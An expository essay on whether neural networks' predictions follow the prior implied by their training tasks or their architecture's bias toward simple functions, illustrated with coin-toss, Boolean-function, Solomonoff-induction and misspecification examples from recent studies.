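# Which prior explains a neural network's behaviour: the distribution of its training tasks or its own preference for simple solutions

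## Two candidates for the prior

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs score well on a set of examples. The finished weights determine how the network responds to any input, but they are hard to interpret, partly because there are so many of them. A large language model has billions. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks do, often trace how particular weights and internal signals produce an output.

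Another approach starts from the training problem. The researcher works out how an ideal solver of that problem would behave, called the normative solution, and then checks whether the network behaves the same way. The idea comes from the computational level of explanation in cognitive science. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) defines this level as the study of what abstract problem a system solves and what the ideal solution looks like. The mechanism is studied separately. A related programme, rational analysis, treats behaviour as an optimal adaptation to the data a learner meets. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) applies rational analysis to networks. If a property of the training data accounts for a behaviour, the behaviour may be a rational response to that data.

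If a network approximates the normative solution, researchers can predict its behaviour from a description of its training problem, without examining its weights. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on three families of prediction problems. A formula built from ideal predictors, with three fitted constants, matched the networks' forecasts almost perfectly throughout training.

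An ideal solver with limited evidence has to start from some assumption, known in Bayesian statistics as the prior. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) breaks a language model's problem down into the objective (predict the next word), the distribution of training text and the architecture. The training text suggests one candidate for the prior, the distribution that generated the training data. The architecture suggests another, a preference for simple solutions that comes from the network and the way it learns. The two can lead to the same predictions on familiar inputs, so it has been hard to tell which one explains the network's behaviour.

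### A coin of unknown bias

An imaginary mint makes biased coins. The bias θ, a coin's chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone picks a coin, tosses it n times, reports the results and asks for the chance of heads on the next toss.

The bias is the task here: the hidden quantity that generates one sequence. The even spread over biases is the prior. A coin of bias θ produces a given run of tosses containing h heads with probability θ^h (1−θ)^(n−h). Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by that probability and rescales the result so that it adds up to one, which gives the posterior, the distribution over biases in the light of the tosses. To forecast the next toss, one averages the forecasts of all possible biases, weighting each by its posterior probability. That average is the posterior predictive, and for the uniform prior it comes to

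(h + 1) / (n + 2).

So the forecast is 1/2 before any toss, 4/5 after three heads in a row and 11/12 after ten.

Now suppose the mint makes only two kinds of coin, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, in equal numbers. After three heads the posterior predictive is 0.79, close to the 0.8 that the uniform prior gives. After ten heads it is still just under 0.8, because no coin from this mint has a higher bias, while the uniform prior gives 0.92. The tosses and the rule of inference are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the prior.

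### Why training on log loss leads to the posterior predictive

A network reads a context (the symbols so far) and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. Its penalty is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The penalty is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and about ten bits for 1/1000. An optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is enough to train a network to approximate Bayesian prediction, even though training never explicitly uses Bayes's rule. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) gives an equivalent proof for networks that read a small dataset and predict one further label.

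The experimenter draws a task θ from a distribution P(θ), the training prior, and then a sequence x from P(x | θ). The network assigns the whole sequence a probability q(x), the product of its successive forecasts, so the log losses along the sequence add up to −log q(x). The expected loss is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) [−log q(x)].

The network never receives θ. Its q(x) is the same whichever task produced x, so the sum over tasks can come first, and the expected loss becomes

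−Σ_x P(x) log q(x), with P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ).

P(x) is the mixture of all the tasks, each weighted by its prior probability. This second expression equals the entropy of P, which no choice of weights can change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to q. The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits that forecasts from q cost when the data follow P. It is never negative and reaches zero only when q and P agree. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to the network that reproduces the mixture. Conditioning the mixture on a context c gives the forecast

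P(next | c) = Σ_θ P(θ | c) P(next | θ, c),

which is the posterior predictive under the training prior.

Of the training sequences from the first mint that open with three heads, four fifths continue with a fourth. A network that learns how often each continuation follows each opening arrives at the Bayesian forecast, because the frequencies in the data are already averaged over coins. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the forecasts adapt to a new coin only through the context. Researchers call this adaptation in-context learning.

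The agreement can be very close. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one two-layer transformer on coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tested both on the same sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The exact Bayesian calculation with the two priors gives a difference of 2.290 bits.

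The derivation describes the optimum, which a real network reaches only under certain conditions. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, list three: unlimited training data, a network able to represent the posterior predictive, and training that finds the best weights. They also give an example in which the second condition fails. A transformer of the kind they used averages over its context without regard to order, so it makes the same forecast after five heads as after fifty, although the correct probability of heads is higher after fifty. Feder and Urbanke found a milder shortfall on sequences whose shared structure the network had to discover afresh each time. After 1,024 symbols, the loss of their two-layer networks was 0.13 to 0.14 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew the task, compared with 0.038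 higher for the ideal Bayesian predictor. Eight-layer networks with more training reduced the gap to 0.040.

"Unlimited data" is also ambiguous when the training tasks are a finite sample from a broader population, because the prior could be the distribution over the sampled tasks or over the whole population. The regression experiments with a limited set of tasks address this question.

### Inputs on which the loss has little or no force

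Even with every condition met, the derivation does not fix the network's behaviour everywhere. At any given position in the sequence, the excess of the network's expected loss over the ideal is

Σ_c P(c) · KL( P(· | c) ‖ q(· | c) ).

The training loss weights each context by its probability under the training distribution. A large error in a rare context therefore adds very little to the loss, and an error in a context that has zero probability adds nothing.

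The second mint shows how weak the pressure can get. Suppose a context has 60 heads in 100 tosses. Neither coin fits it well, since even the 0.8 coin should give about 80 heads, and 60 is five standard deviations short. But the 0.2 coin fits worse by a factor of about a trillion, so the posterior predictive is 0.8 to many decimal places. If a network instead forecasts 0.6, the frequency it has just observed, the error adds 0.13 bits to its expected loss in that context. Such a context turns up about once in a million sequences, so the error adds roughly 0.00000015 bits to the average loss at that position. Feder and Urbanke report gaps to the ideal of below 0.01 bits per symbol for their largest networks. That is a very good match, but 0.01 bits is still tens of thousands of times the average loss this error adds, so the match doesn't rule out errors of this sort.

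We can separate inputs into three kinds. Ordinary inputs look like typical products of at least one training task, such as 100 tosses with 80 heads. An ordinary input can still be rare, since any particular sequence of 100 tosses is rare. But sequences with about 80 heads are common as a class, and a network that has learned to count heads gets all of them right. Training pushes the network's predictions strongly towards the posterior predictive on such inputs.

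Other inputs are possible, but every training task fits them badly, like the 60 heads. The posterior predictive is defined for these inputs and may be extremely confident, but training has done little to make the network match it. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter found that their networks drifted away from the exact posterior as the data became less likely, well before the probability reached zero. They list a practical definition of a network's support (the set of inputs its training covers) as an open problem.

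Drift is not inevitable, though. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of coordinates, and in training the two coordinates followed independent random processes. The test scrambled the symbols with a fixed permutation, which destroyed the independence. An ideal predictor that keeps its training prior still fits two independent processes, so it incurs a penalty for the mistake however long the sequence is. The calculated long-run penalty was 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the ideal predictor's was 2.299 and the transformer's was 2.309. This is good evidence that the training prior can govern behaviour outside the training family. It is somewhat weaker than the same agreement on ordinary inputs, where a zero gap in expected loss implies identical forecasts, because two predictors can have equal losses off the training distribution while making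 different forecasts.

Prompts to language models may often be of this second kind. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, note that a prompt listing unrelated people with their nationalities contains jumps that are rare in ordinary documents, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They prove that Bayesian inference can still pick out the intended pattern if each example provides more information about the pattern than the odd format takes away. The proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly, so it describes the posterior predictive. It does not show whether a real network follows the posterior predictive on improbable prompts.

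The third kind is impossible inputs. If the mint makes only two-headed and two-tailed coins, the context "heads, tails" has probability zero for either coin. Bayes's rule then gives zero divided by zero, so there is no posterior predictive to approximate, and the network can do anything on such inputs and still get a perfect training score. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter illustrated this with 100 small networks that learned to label the number 0 as 0 and the number 1 as 1, and saw no other inputs. All of them labelled 0 and 1 reliably, but their outputs for values in between varied with the random seed. When the experimenters added a little noise to the training inputs, which made values in between possible, the networks behaved much more alike.

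### Simplicity as a prior

The second candidate is based on description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language. An efficient code gives an item of probability P a codeword of about −log2 P bits, so a hypothesis with prior probability 1/1024 gets a codeword of about ten bits. A simplicity prior goes the other way, from description lengths to probabilities, and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

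Ortega and colleagues give the example of the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, which might continue with 5 or with 29, since the polynomial t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 produces 1, 2, 3, 4, 29. Both rules fit the first four numbers exactly, but a simplicity prior favours 5 because "count upwards" is a shorter rule. Under a training prior, if half the training sequences that began with 1, 2, 3, 4 continued with 29, the posterior predictive would give 29 a probability of one half, regardless of the formula's length.

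Theorists make "short" less dependent on the choice of language by using programs for a universal computer, a machine that can run any program another machine can. The length of the shortest program that outputs an object is its Kolmogorov complexity. Ray Solomonoff built a prior on the same idea in 1964. If fair coin flips supply the bits of a universal computer's program, a particular program of length ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves its weight. The prior probability of a sequence is the sum of the weights of the programs whose output begins with it. The resulting predictor converges on the right forecasts for any source that a computer could simulate.

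Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives several reasons for caution. Neither Kolmogorov complexity nor Solomonoff's predictor is computable, so any practical version uses a stand-in, such as the length of a compressed file. The invariance theorem shows that the choice of universal computer shifts complexities by at most a constant, but for a particular sequence that constant can be arbitrarily large. And every predictor corresponds to some description language in which the sequences it favours have short descriptions, so the claim that a network favours simple solutions is testable only if the measure of simplicity is fixed before looking at what the network did.

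A network's inductive bias is a separate concept. It is whatever in the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser makes a network settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Ortega and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, to include assumptions that a network picks up from its training tasks. An architecture with random starting weights already defines a distribution over functions. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) stresses that this distribution is the prior that matters, and that the architecture shapes it far more than the details of the weight distribution do. Feder, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Simplex Architecture for Large Alphabets*, likewise treat an architecture as a prior over the models it can express. Experiments on Boolean functions and images have tested whether such a distribution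 resembles a simplicity prior. Sterkenburg finds a match with one compression method interesting but sees little sense in calling it an approximation to Solomonoff's universal prior.

The two candidates can apply to different objects. The training prior is a distribution over tasks, such as biases of a coin, while an inductive bias acts on whole predictors, which are complete rules for turning contexts into forecasts. Feder and Urbanke describe two stages of learning. During training, the network must find the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the difficulty depends on how complex that predictor is for the architecture. Within each new sequence, the predictor must then find the task. So a network with a strong inductive bias towards simple predictors can still, given enough training, make forecasts that follow the training prior exactly.

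### What a network should do and what it does

A prior can serve as a standard for what a network should do, or as a description, which is a hypothesis about what the network does. As a standard, it determines the forecasts with the lowest expected loss for a stated problem. If a network fails to count coin tosses, it falls short of the standard, but its failure refutes only the description.

No prior can predict sequences from the training distribution better than the training prior, and a simplicity prior can at best match it. An argument that networks should favour simplicity must therefore concern a different problem, such as predicting when the tasks aren't known in advance. Solomonoff's convergence result seems to support favouring simplicity in that case, but Sterkenburg replies that the convergence comes from giving every computable hypothesis some positive weight, and that it is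 unclear what the preference for short programs adds.

Answering the descriptive question takes experiments, and comparing forecasts is not always enough. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) show in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that two different priors can lead to the same average prediction. They instead have the network generate long sequences of tosses from an empty context and record the share of heads in each. The distribution of those shares estimates the prior that the network behaves as if it had. For a transformer trained on coins whose biases were drawn uniformly, the recovered prior was close to uniform. When the network was given a context of 32 tosses with 5 heads, the same procedure produced a distribution close to the exact posterior.

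Results like that one fit either account, since enough data on ordinary inputs would also drive a learner that prefers simple predictors to the posterior predictive. The two accounts are easier to tell apart on inputs where training doesn't fully determine the network's behaviour. On inputs that every training task fits badly, both priors give definite predictions, which can differ. On impossible inputs the training prior gives no prediction, so a regular pattern in what networks do there must have another source, and inductive bias is the obvious candidate.

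## Boolean functions and images: the network's own preference for simplicity

An inductive bias is easiest to isolate before training, when no data have influenced the weights. Even with random weights, the network computes some function of its inputs. If some functions come up much more often than others over many random draws of the weights, the cause must be the architecture and the distribution of initial weights.

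Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this for Boolean functions, which take a row of zeros and ones and return a single zero or one. Their network had 7 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output. Seven binary inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so each function is a truth table with 128 rows, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. The network could express almost all of them. The researchers drew random weights, recorded the 128 outputs, and repeated this up to ten billion times. They estimated the probability of a function f, written P(f), as the share of draws that produced it.

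Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if every function were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has a probability proportional to 1/r. For 2^128 functions, this gives a probability of about 1.1% for the most common function and 3 × 10^(−41) for the rarest, a range of roughly 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, since ten billion draws provide very little information about functions rarer than one in ten billion. The argument for extrapolating is that the curve fits the observed frequencies without any adjustable constants. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

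To find out whether the common functions were simple, the researchers wrote each one as a string of 128 bits and measured its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm splits a string into pieces that have not appeared earlier, so a repetitive string needs few pieces. The complexity is the number of pieces, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times 7, the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. A function that always returns 0 has a complexity of 7 by definition. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Other measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, gave similar results.

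A result from algorithmic information theory suggests why. Take a simple procedure that turns random inputs into outputs, with many inputs leading to the same output. Under some further conditions, the probability of an output x satisfies

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b),

where K(x) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the procedure but not on x. For a neural network, the random inputs are the weights, and the procedure is to put them into the network and read off its truth table. That procedure has a short description even when the table does not. The result doesn't prove that some outputs must be more probable than others, but if they are, the complex ones can't be among the most probable.

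### Filling in a truth table

A smaller table shows how such a prior affects predictions. Three binary inputs, a, b and c, give 8 rows. Suppose a learner has seen that 000, 001 and 010 give 0, and that 100 and 101 give 1. The remaining rows, 011, 110 and 111, can be completed in 2^3 = 8 ways, all of which fit the data. The lengths below are illustrative, and the simplicity weights are proportional to 2^(−length).

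| Outputs for 011, 110, 111 | A rule that produces them | Illustrative length in bits | Simplicity weight | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | a | 3 | 63.4% | 12.5% |
| 0, 0, 0 | a and not b | 5 | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| 1, 1, 1 | a or (b and c) | 7 | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| 0, 0, 1 | a and (c or not b) | 7 | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| 0, 1, 0 | a and not (b and c) | 7 | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| 1, 0, 1 | c if b is 1, otherwise a | 7 | 4.0% | 12.5% |
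| 1, 1, 0 | a, flipped if b and c are both 1 | 7 | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| 1, 0, 0 | (a and not b) or (b and c and not a) | 9 | 1.0% | 12.5% |

The forecast for row 111 is the total weight of the completions that put a 1 there. With the simplicity weights it is 75%, mostly because of the rule "copy a". With equal weights it is 50%, as it would be for any missing row, whatever the other rows contained. A learner with equal weights can only memorise the rows it has seen, so any network that does better than chance on unseen rows must have some bias.

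### Whether training keeps the bias

Random weights describe an untrained network, so the bias matters for trained networks only if gradient descent, the usual training method, preserves it. With P(f) as the prior and data without noise, Bayes's rule removes every function that gets a training example wrong and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether gradient descent finds the remaining functions in the same proportions.

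They trained a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images from MNIST. Each network started from new random weights and trained until it classified every training image correctly. They then recorded its labels for 100 test images and treated those labels as the function it had found, so there were 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30.

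Drawing random weights until a set fit all 10,000 images would take far too long, so the Bayesian sample came from a Gaussian process, which can be conditioned on the training images directly. This is a distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide. The sample contained a million draws. It shared 913 functions with the gradient-descent sample, and these accounted for 97.70% of the gradient-descent runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of either sample, and a function's two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the Bayesian sample.

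Mingard and colleagues found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. They conclude that most of the bias is present before training and that the optimiser makes smaller adjustments. The evidence covers only functions common enough to appear in the samples, and they conjecture that the agreement holds for the rest.

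Valle Pérez and colleagues made a similar comparison on the Boolean network, and it also calls for caution. Plain gradient descent failed to reach zero training error, so they had to use two variants of it. The match with Bayesian sampling was significantly worse when they gave the Gaussian process a smaller spread of weights, so the quality of the agreement depended on a constant they had to choose.

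### Weakening the bias

These results show that simple functions are common and that trained networks find them. To show that the bias is responsible for good predictions, one would change it and see whether the predictions change too. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using networks whose units apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve. If the starting weights of such a network have a small spread, the network is in the ordered regime, where similar inputs remain similar as they pass through the layers. A large spread puts it in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and random networks compute more complex functions.

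The researchers returned to Boolean functions with 7 inputs, using networks of ten layers, and varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8. The number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. If P(f), the probability of each function, halves with every extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. This is close to what they saw at a standard deviation of 1. At 8, they estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but P(f) fell too slowly to cancel the growth in their number, so most random networks computed complex ones.

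After training on 64 of the 128 rows, both kinds of network were tested on the other 64. On simple target functions, the networks with the weaker bias toward simplicity generalised significantly worse. They tended to learn functions more complex than the target, while those with the stronger bias usually learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets, as one would expect if the bias helps only when the target is simple.

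The spread of the starting weights also changes where gradient descent begins, so the two kinds of network differ in more than their prior. To address this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training from the prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all rows fits m random training rows with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.1 and m = 64, that is roughly one in 850. For each complexity, they calculated this probability for the functions closest to the target and multiplied it by the prior probability of that complexity. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that training found, for both the strong and the weak bias. This makes it much harder to attribute the difference to the optimiser alone.

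Test error also rose with the spread of the weights for networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Corrupting a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the networks with a stronger bias towards simplicity.

### The step to Solomonoff's prior

The network's bias resembles Solomonoff's prior, which weights programs by their length. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that neural networks may "intrinsically approximate universal induction", though they say the connection needs more theoretical work. The 2023 experiments by Mingard and colleagues leave open whether the resemblance is superficial or deep.

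The formula behind the Boolean results doesn't support identifying the network's prior with Solomonoff's, because it gives only an upper limit on probability. It prevents complex functions from being common but allows simple functions to be rare. The theory adds that a randomly drawn function will typically have a probability near the limit, but there could still be many simple functions that are hardly ever drawn. Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, assigns a weight of at least 2^(−ℓ) to anything that a program of ℓ bits can produce.

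A pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output looks patternless. Solomonoff's prior gives that output substantial weight because the program is short, but Valle Pérez and colleagues expect that neural networks will not predict it. Practical measures like Lempel-Ziv complexity also wrongly rate the output as highly complex. The networks' bias therefore seems to favour regularities that a compression algorithm can detect, a narrower class than everything a short program can produce.

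The other difficulty is that a rule's length depends on the reference language used to measure it. In the small truth table, "copy a" had a length of 3 bits and "a, flipped if b and c are both 1" had a length of 7. A language with a single symbol for the flipped rule could reverse these lengths. The forecast probability of a 1 in row 111 would then drop from 75% to 16%, with the same data and the same formula for the weights. The Boolean finding is more robust because several measures of complexity agree, so it doesn't depend on the quirks of Lempel-Ziv. But the measures also disagree in places, and Valle Pérez and colleagues consider it an open question which one best captures the regularities of the real world.

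Sterkenburg makes this objection to the Mingard experiments in particular. Any computable predictor counts as a finite approximation to Solomonoff's predictor if one constructs a suitable universal computer. One can design the computer so that, within the limits of the approximation, it runs only that predictor's program. The claim that a network approximates Solomonoff's prior therefore rules out no computable predictor unless one first argues for a particular computer. A finite approximation also lacks the convergence guarantee that made Solomonoff's predictor attractive. Sterkenburg proposes instead to start from the match with Lempel-Ziv and ask which kinds of data this bias is appropriate for.

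This criticism leaves the measurements intact. A bias towards functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity is a definite, testable claim, and the experiments support it.

### Small weights and short programs

A theorem from November 2026 makes a more direct connection with Kolmogorov complexity. It concerns the size of a network's weights, which weight decay, a standard part of training, pushes towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that for a certain class of networks the smallest weights that can compute a function f satisfy

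min ‖θ‖^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f).

Here θ is the list of weights, ‖θ‖^p is the sum of their absolute values, each raised to a power p of at least 1 (the sum of their squares if p is 2), δ is the step between the values a weight can take, and K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one as K(f) grows.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. Since weights come in steps of δ, every non-zero weight adds at least δ^p to the norm, so a network with a small norm has few non-zero weights. A program can describe the network by listing their positions, which takes about log2 n bits for each of n weights. Conversely, a network can store a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a large matrix, and then run it. The position of each non-zero entry encodes about log2 K(f) bits, which gives the formula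 its logarithm.

Several assumptions limit what this implies for ordinary networks. The theorem applies to looped transformers, which pass their input through the same layer repeatedly and gain memory with every pass, so they can run any program, unlike the small Boolean networks. It requires weights of fixed precision and concerns the smallest weights that exist, which training may not find. It holds only in the limit of very complex functions. For a program of about a million bits, the storage scheme in the proof uses roughly 390,000 non-zero weights, about seven times what the limiting formula gives.

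The limit also lets the theorem avoid the problem of the reference language, because the constant in the invariance theorem stops mattering once K(f) is large enough. But for the same reason, the theorem can't determine which of two particular functions needs the smaller weights, and it doesn't restrict any finite set of functions, such as the truth tables with 7 inputs.

Musat also asked whether a prior over weights would reproduce a prior over programs, as it must if it is to be identified with Solomonoff's prior. The partial answer is no. If one draws all the weights of ever larger networks independently from the same distribution, either the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit and networks with small weights become vanishingly rare, or almost all the networks never produce any output. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still lead to a sensible prior over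 programs. For now, the theorem supports a link between simplicity and the smallest possible weights, while the Boolean experiments concern the share of all random weights that compute a function, and neither result implies the other.

### Which features a network uses as the data grow

A bias towards simplicity competes with the data, and the balance changes with the size of the training set. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe this with a two-part code. The first part of the code describes a predictor p, which takes L(p) bits. The second describes the training labels with the help of p. Leaving out the randomness that no predictor can remove, the expected total for N examples is

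L(p) + N · d(p),

where d(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that p costs compared with the true probabilities. The first term is fixed and the second grows with N, so the best predictor can change as the data increase. For instance, suppose one rule takes 200 bits to describe and costs 0.5 extra bits per label, while a more accurate rule takes 2,000 bits and costs 0.05. The simple rule gives the shorter total until N reaches 1,800/0.45 = 4,000 examples.

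Experiments tested this on altered MNIST images, which the network had to classify by whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easier clue than its shape but less reliable. Some images also had a small watermark that predicted the label well if the network memorised enough patterns. As the theory predicts, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when data were plentiful. In the experiments with watermarks, they switched from shape to the watermarks as the training set grew, and they switched later when there were more patterns to memorise. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed training-set sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. The switches were more gradual than the theory predicts, probably because a network can use two features at once.

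To estimate the description length L(p), Marty and colleagues trained a network on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the excess loss before the network had learned to use that feature. "Simple" therefore means quickly learned by this kind of network. This definition avoids an arbitrary choice of reference language because the measure comes from the learner itself, but it also means that the high correlation is not independent evidence that networks favour short programs. The experiment does support the trade-off, in which networks come to rely on features that are slow to learn once there are enough data to make them worthwhile.

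In this account, a network with unlimited data learns the predictor with the lowest loss on the training distribution, however complex that predictor is. In the watermark case, this predictor infers which of several sources an image came from and weights its forecast accordingly, much like the posterior predictive. On this view, the network's bias determines how much data it needs to learn that predictor.

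### Simple images after training on complex ones

In one study of image models, simplicity seems to outweigh the training data. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) used several kinds of trained model to estimate the probability density of CIFAR-10 test images, then ranked the images by density. Smooth images with plain backgrounds ranked highest and busy images lowest. The rank correlation between estimated density and simplicity, measured by JPEG file size, was 0.73 for iGPT and 0.90 for PixelCNN++, both of which predict an image pixel by pixel. DINOv2, which was trained on images of much higher resolution, was an exception, and its ranking was almost unrelated to those of most other models.

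The researchers then retrained some of the models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, which were the most complex, and then on a single complex image. The rankings hardly changed. After training on one image, iGPT's ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the original at one point in training and 0.94 at another. For Glow, a model that transforms images into random noise and back, the figures were 0.89 and 0.84. The abundance of simple images in the training data therefore can't be the whole explanation.

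But a predictor can give simple images a high density without having any prior for simple functions. Suppose a mint makes only coins that land heads with probability 0.8. The probability of 100 heads in a row is about 2 × 10^(−10), while any particular sequence of 100 flips with 80 heads has a probability of about 2 × 10^(−22). The simpler sequence is about a trillion times as probable, although almost all sequences from these coins have close to 80 heads. Something similar may happen with images, because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other even in a busy photograph. A model that learned only this would give smooth images a high density. Lu and colleagues don't claim to have a final theory of the effect. The effect is robust evidence about how models rank inputs, but weaker evidence that networks have a simplicity prior of their own.

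### No competing distribution of tasks

Each network in the Boolean experiments learned from some rows of a single truth table rather than from many tables drawn from a distribution, so it had no training prior to learn. The functions that fitted those rows all had the same training error, so only the network's own bias could favour one over another. Such experiments can show that a bias exists and measure its strength, but they can't show that it outweighs a training prior that favours something else.

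A training prior would change the forecast for the small truth table. Suppose a network receives the five known rows as context and must predict row 111. Among the training tables that contain those five rows, 10% follow the rule "copy a" and 90% follow the flipped rule. The ideal forecast of a 1 is then 10%, while the illustrative simplicity weights gave 75%. A network that forecast 75% would lose an average of 1.37 bits more than the ideal forecast each time it saw this context. But if the context is very rare, the network's own bias could determine the forecast, as with the improbable coin tosses.

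## Coins and curves that no training task fits

A network trained on many different tasks has a training prior it can follow. A good test of whether it does is to give it contexts that none of the tasks fits, because the prior's predictions there are often odd. Statisticians call this misspecification, which means that the true source of the data is not among the hypotheses the prior allows.

### A fair coin after two biased ones

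Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, proposes a test in the note *A Research Question*. A network learns from tosses of two kinds of coin, with heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. It then receives a long run of tosses from a fair coin.

Suppose the 2/3 coin and the 1/3 coin were equally common in training. A head is twice as probable with the 2/3 coin as with the 1/3 coin, and a tail is half as probable, so after h heads and t tails the posterior odds in favour of the 2/3 coin are 2^(h − t). If the coin is fair, the difference between h and t is typically about √n after n tosses. A lead of ten heads after 100 tosses is therefore not unusual, but it gives odds of 1,024 to 1, and the ideal predictor puts the probability of heads at almost exactly 2/3. If tails led by ten instead, the forecast would be almost exactly 1/3. The predictor comes to favour the other coin if the lead switches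 between heads and tails, but as the sequence grows, its forecast is near 1/2 for a shrinking share of the time.

A forecast of 2/3 for heads has a log loss of 0.585 bits when the coin lands heads and 1.585 bits when it lands tails, an average of 1.085 bits for a fair coin. A forecast of 1/2 always has a loss of 1 bit. The ideal predictor for the training prior therefore has an expected loss about 0.085 bits higher than necessary on almost every toss, and further tosses don't reduce this excess. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) makes the general point that the influence of a poorly chosen prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally can't correct a model that excludes the true distribution.

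A simplicity prior can avoid this if it reserves some weight for coins that never occurred in training. Suppose the fair coin starts with 2^(−k) times the combined weight of the two biased coins, a penalty of k bits. On average it gains 0.085 bits per toss on either of them, so it overtakes them after about k/0.085 tosses, or roughly 12k. For k = 10, this gives 118 tosses, but a typical imbalance between heads and tails favours one of the biased coins and raises the figure to about 170. The forecast then settles at 1/2. The two priors give nearly the same forecasts after 20 tosses but quite different ones after 1,000.

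Training does very little to discourage such an extra hypothesis. Including it lowers the probability of any training sequence by a factor of at most 1 + 2^(−k), which raises the training loss by at most log2(1 + 2^(−k)) bits per sequence. For k = 10, that limit is 0.0014 bits, however long the sequence is. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that this problem is widespread and that models with practically the same test loss can behave very differently. In-context learning is one of their examples.

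A network could forecast 1/2 without a simplicity prior, though, because an equal mixture of the two biased coins also forecasts 1/2. A predictor could therefore reach the lowest possible loss by keeping the coins' weights equal instead of updating them. Huszár calls such a weighting more useful than the Bayesian posterior. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) develops a related statistical method that chooses the weights for the quality of the combined forecast. In the paper's examples with bell-shaped distributions, the forecasts are still reasonable when every individual model is wrong.

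### Averages of steps, waves and lines

In experiments from 2024, Müller and colleagues gave transformers up to 100 noisy points from a curve and had them predict its height at another position. Each training curve came from a large but finite set, so the researchers could calculate the exact posterior predictive and compare it with the network's output.

In the first experiment, every training curve was flat, jumped upwards once and was flat again. When the points in the context lay along a straight slope, the network predicted a smooth rising curve, although it had never trained on one. Many step functions with jumps in different places fit such points about equally well, and their average is smooth. The training prior therefore accounts for the smooth prediction without a built-in preference for smooth functions, though someone who saw only the output might infer one.

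The second experiment trained the network on sine waves with the same frequency and height but different horizontal shifts. The network then received points from a wave with two thirds of that frequency. No shift fits these points well, so many shifts keep some weight, and their peaks and troughs cancel when the waves are averaged. The exact posterior predictive is therefore close to a flat line, and so was the network's prediction.

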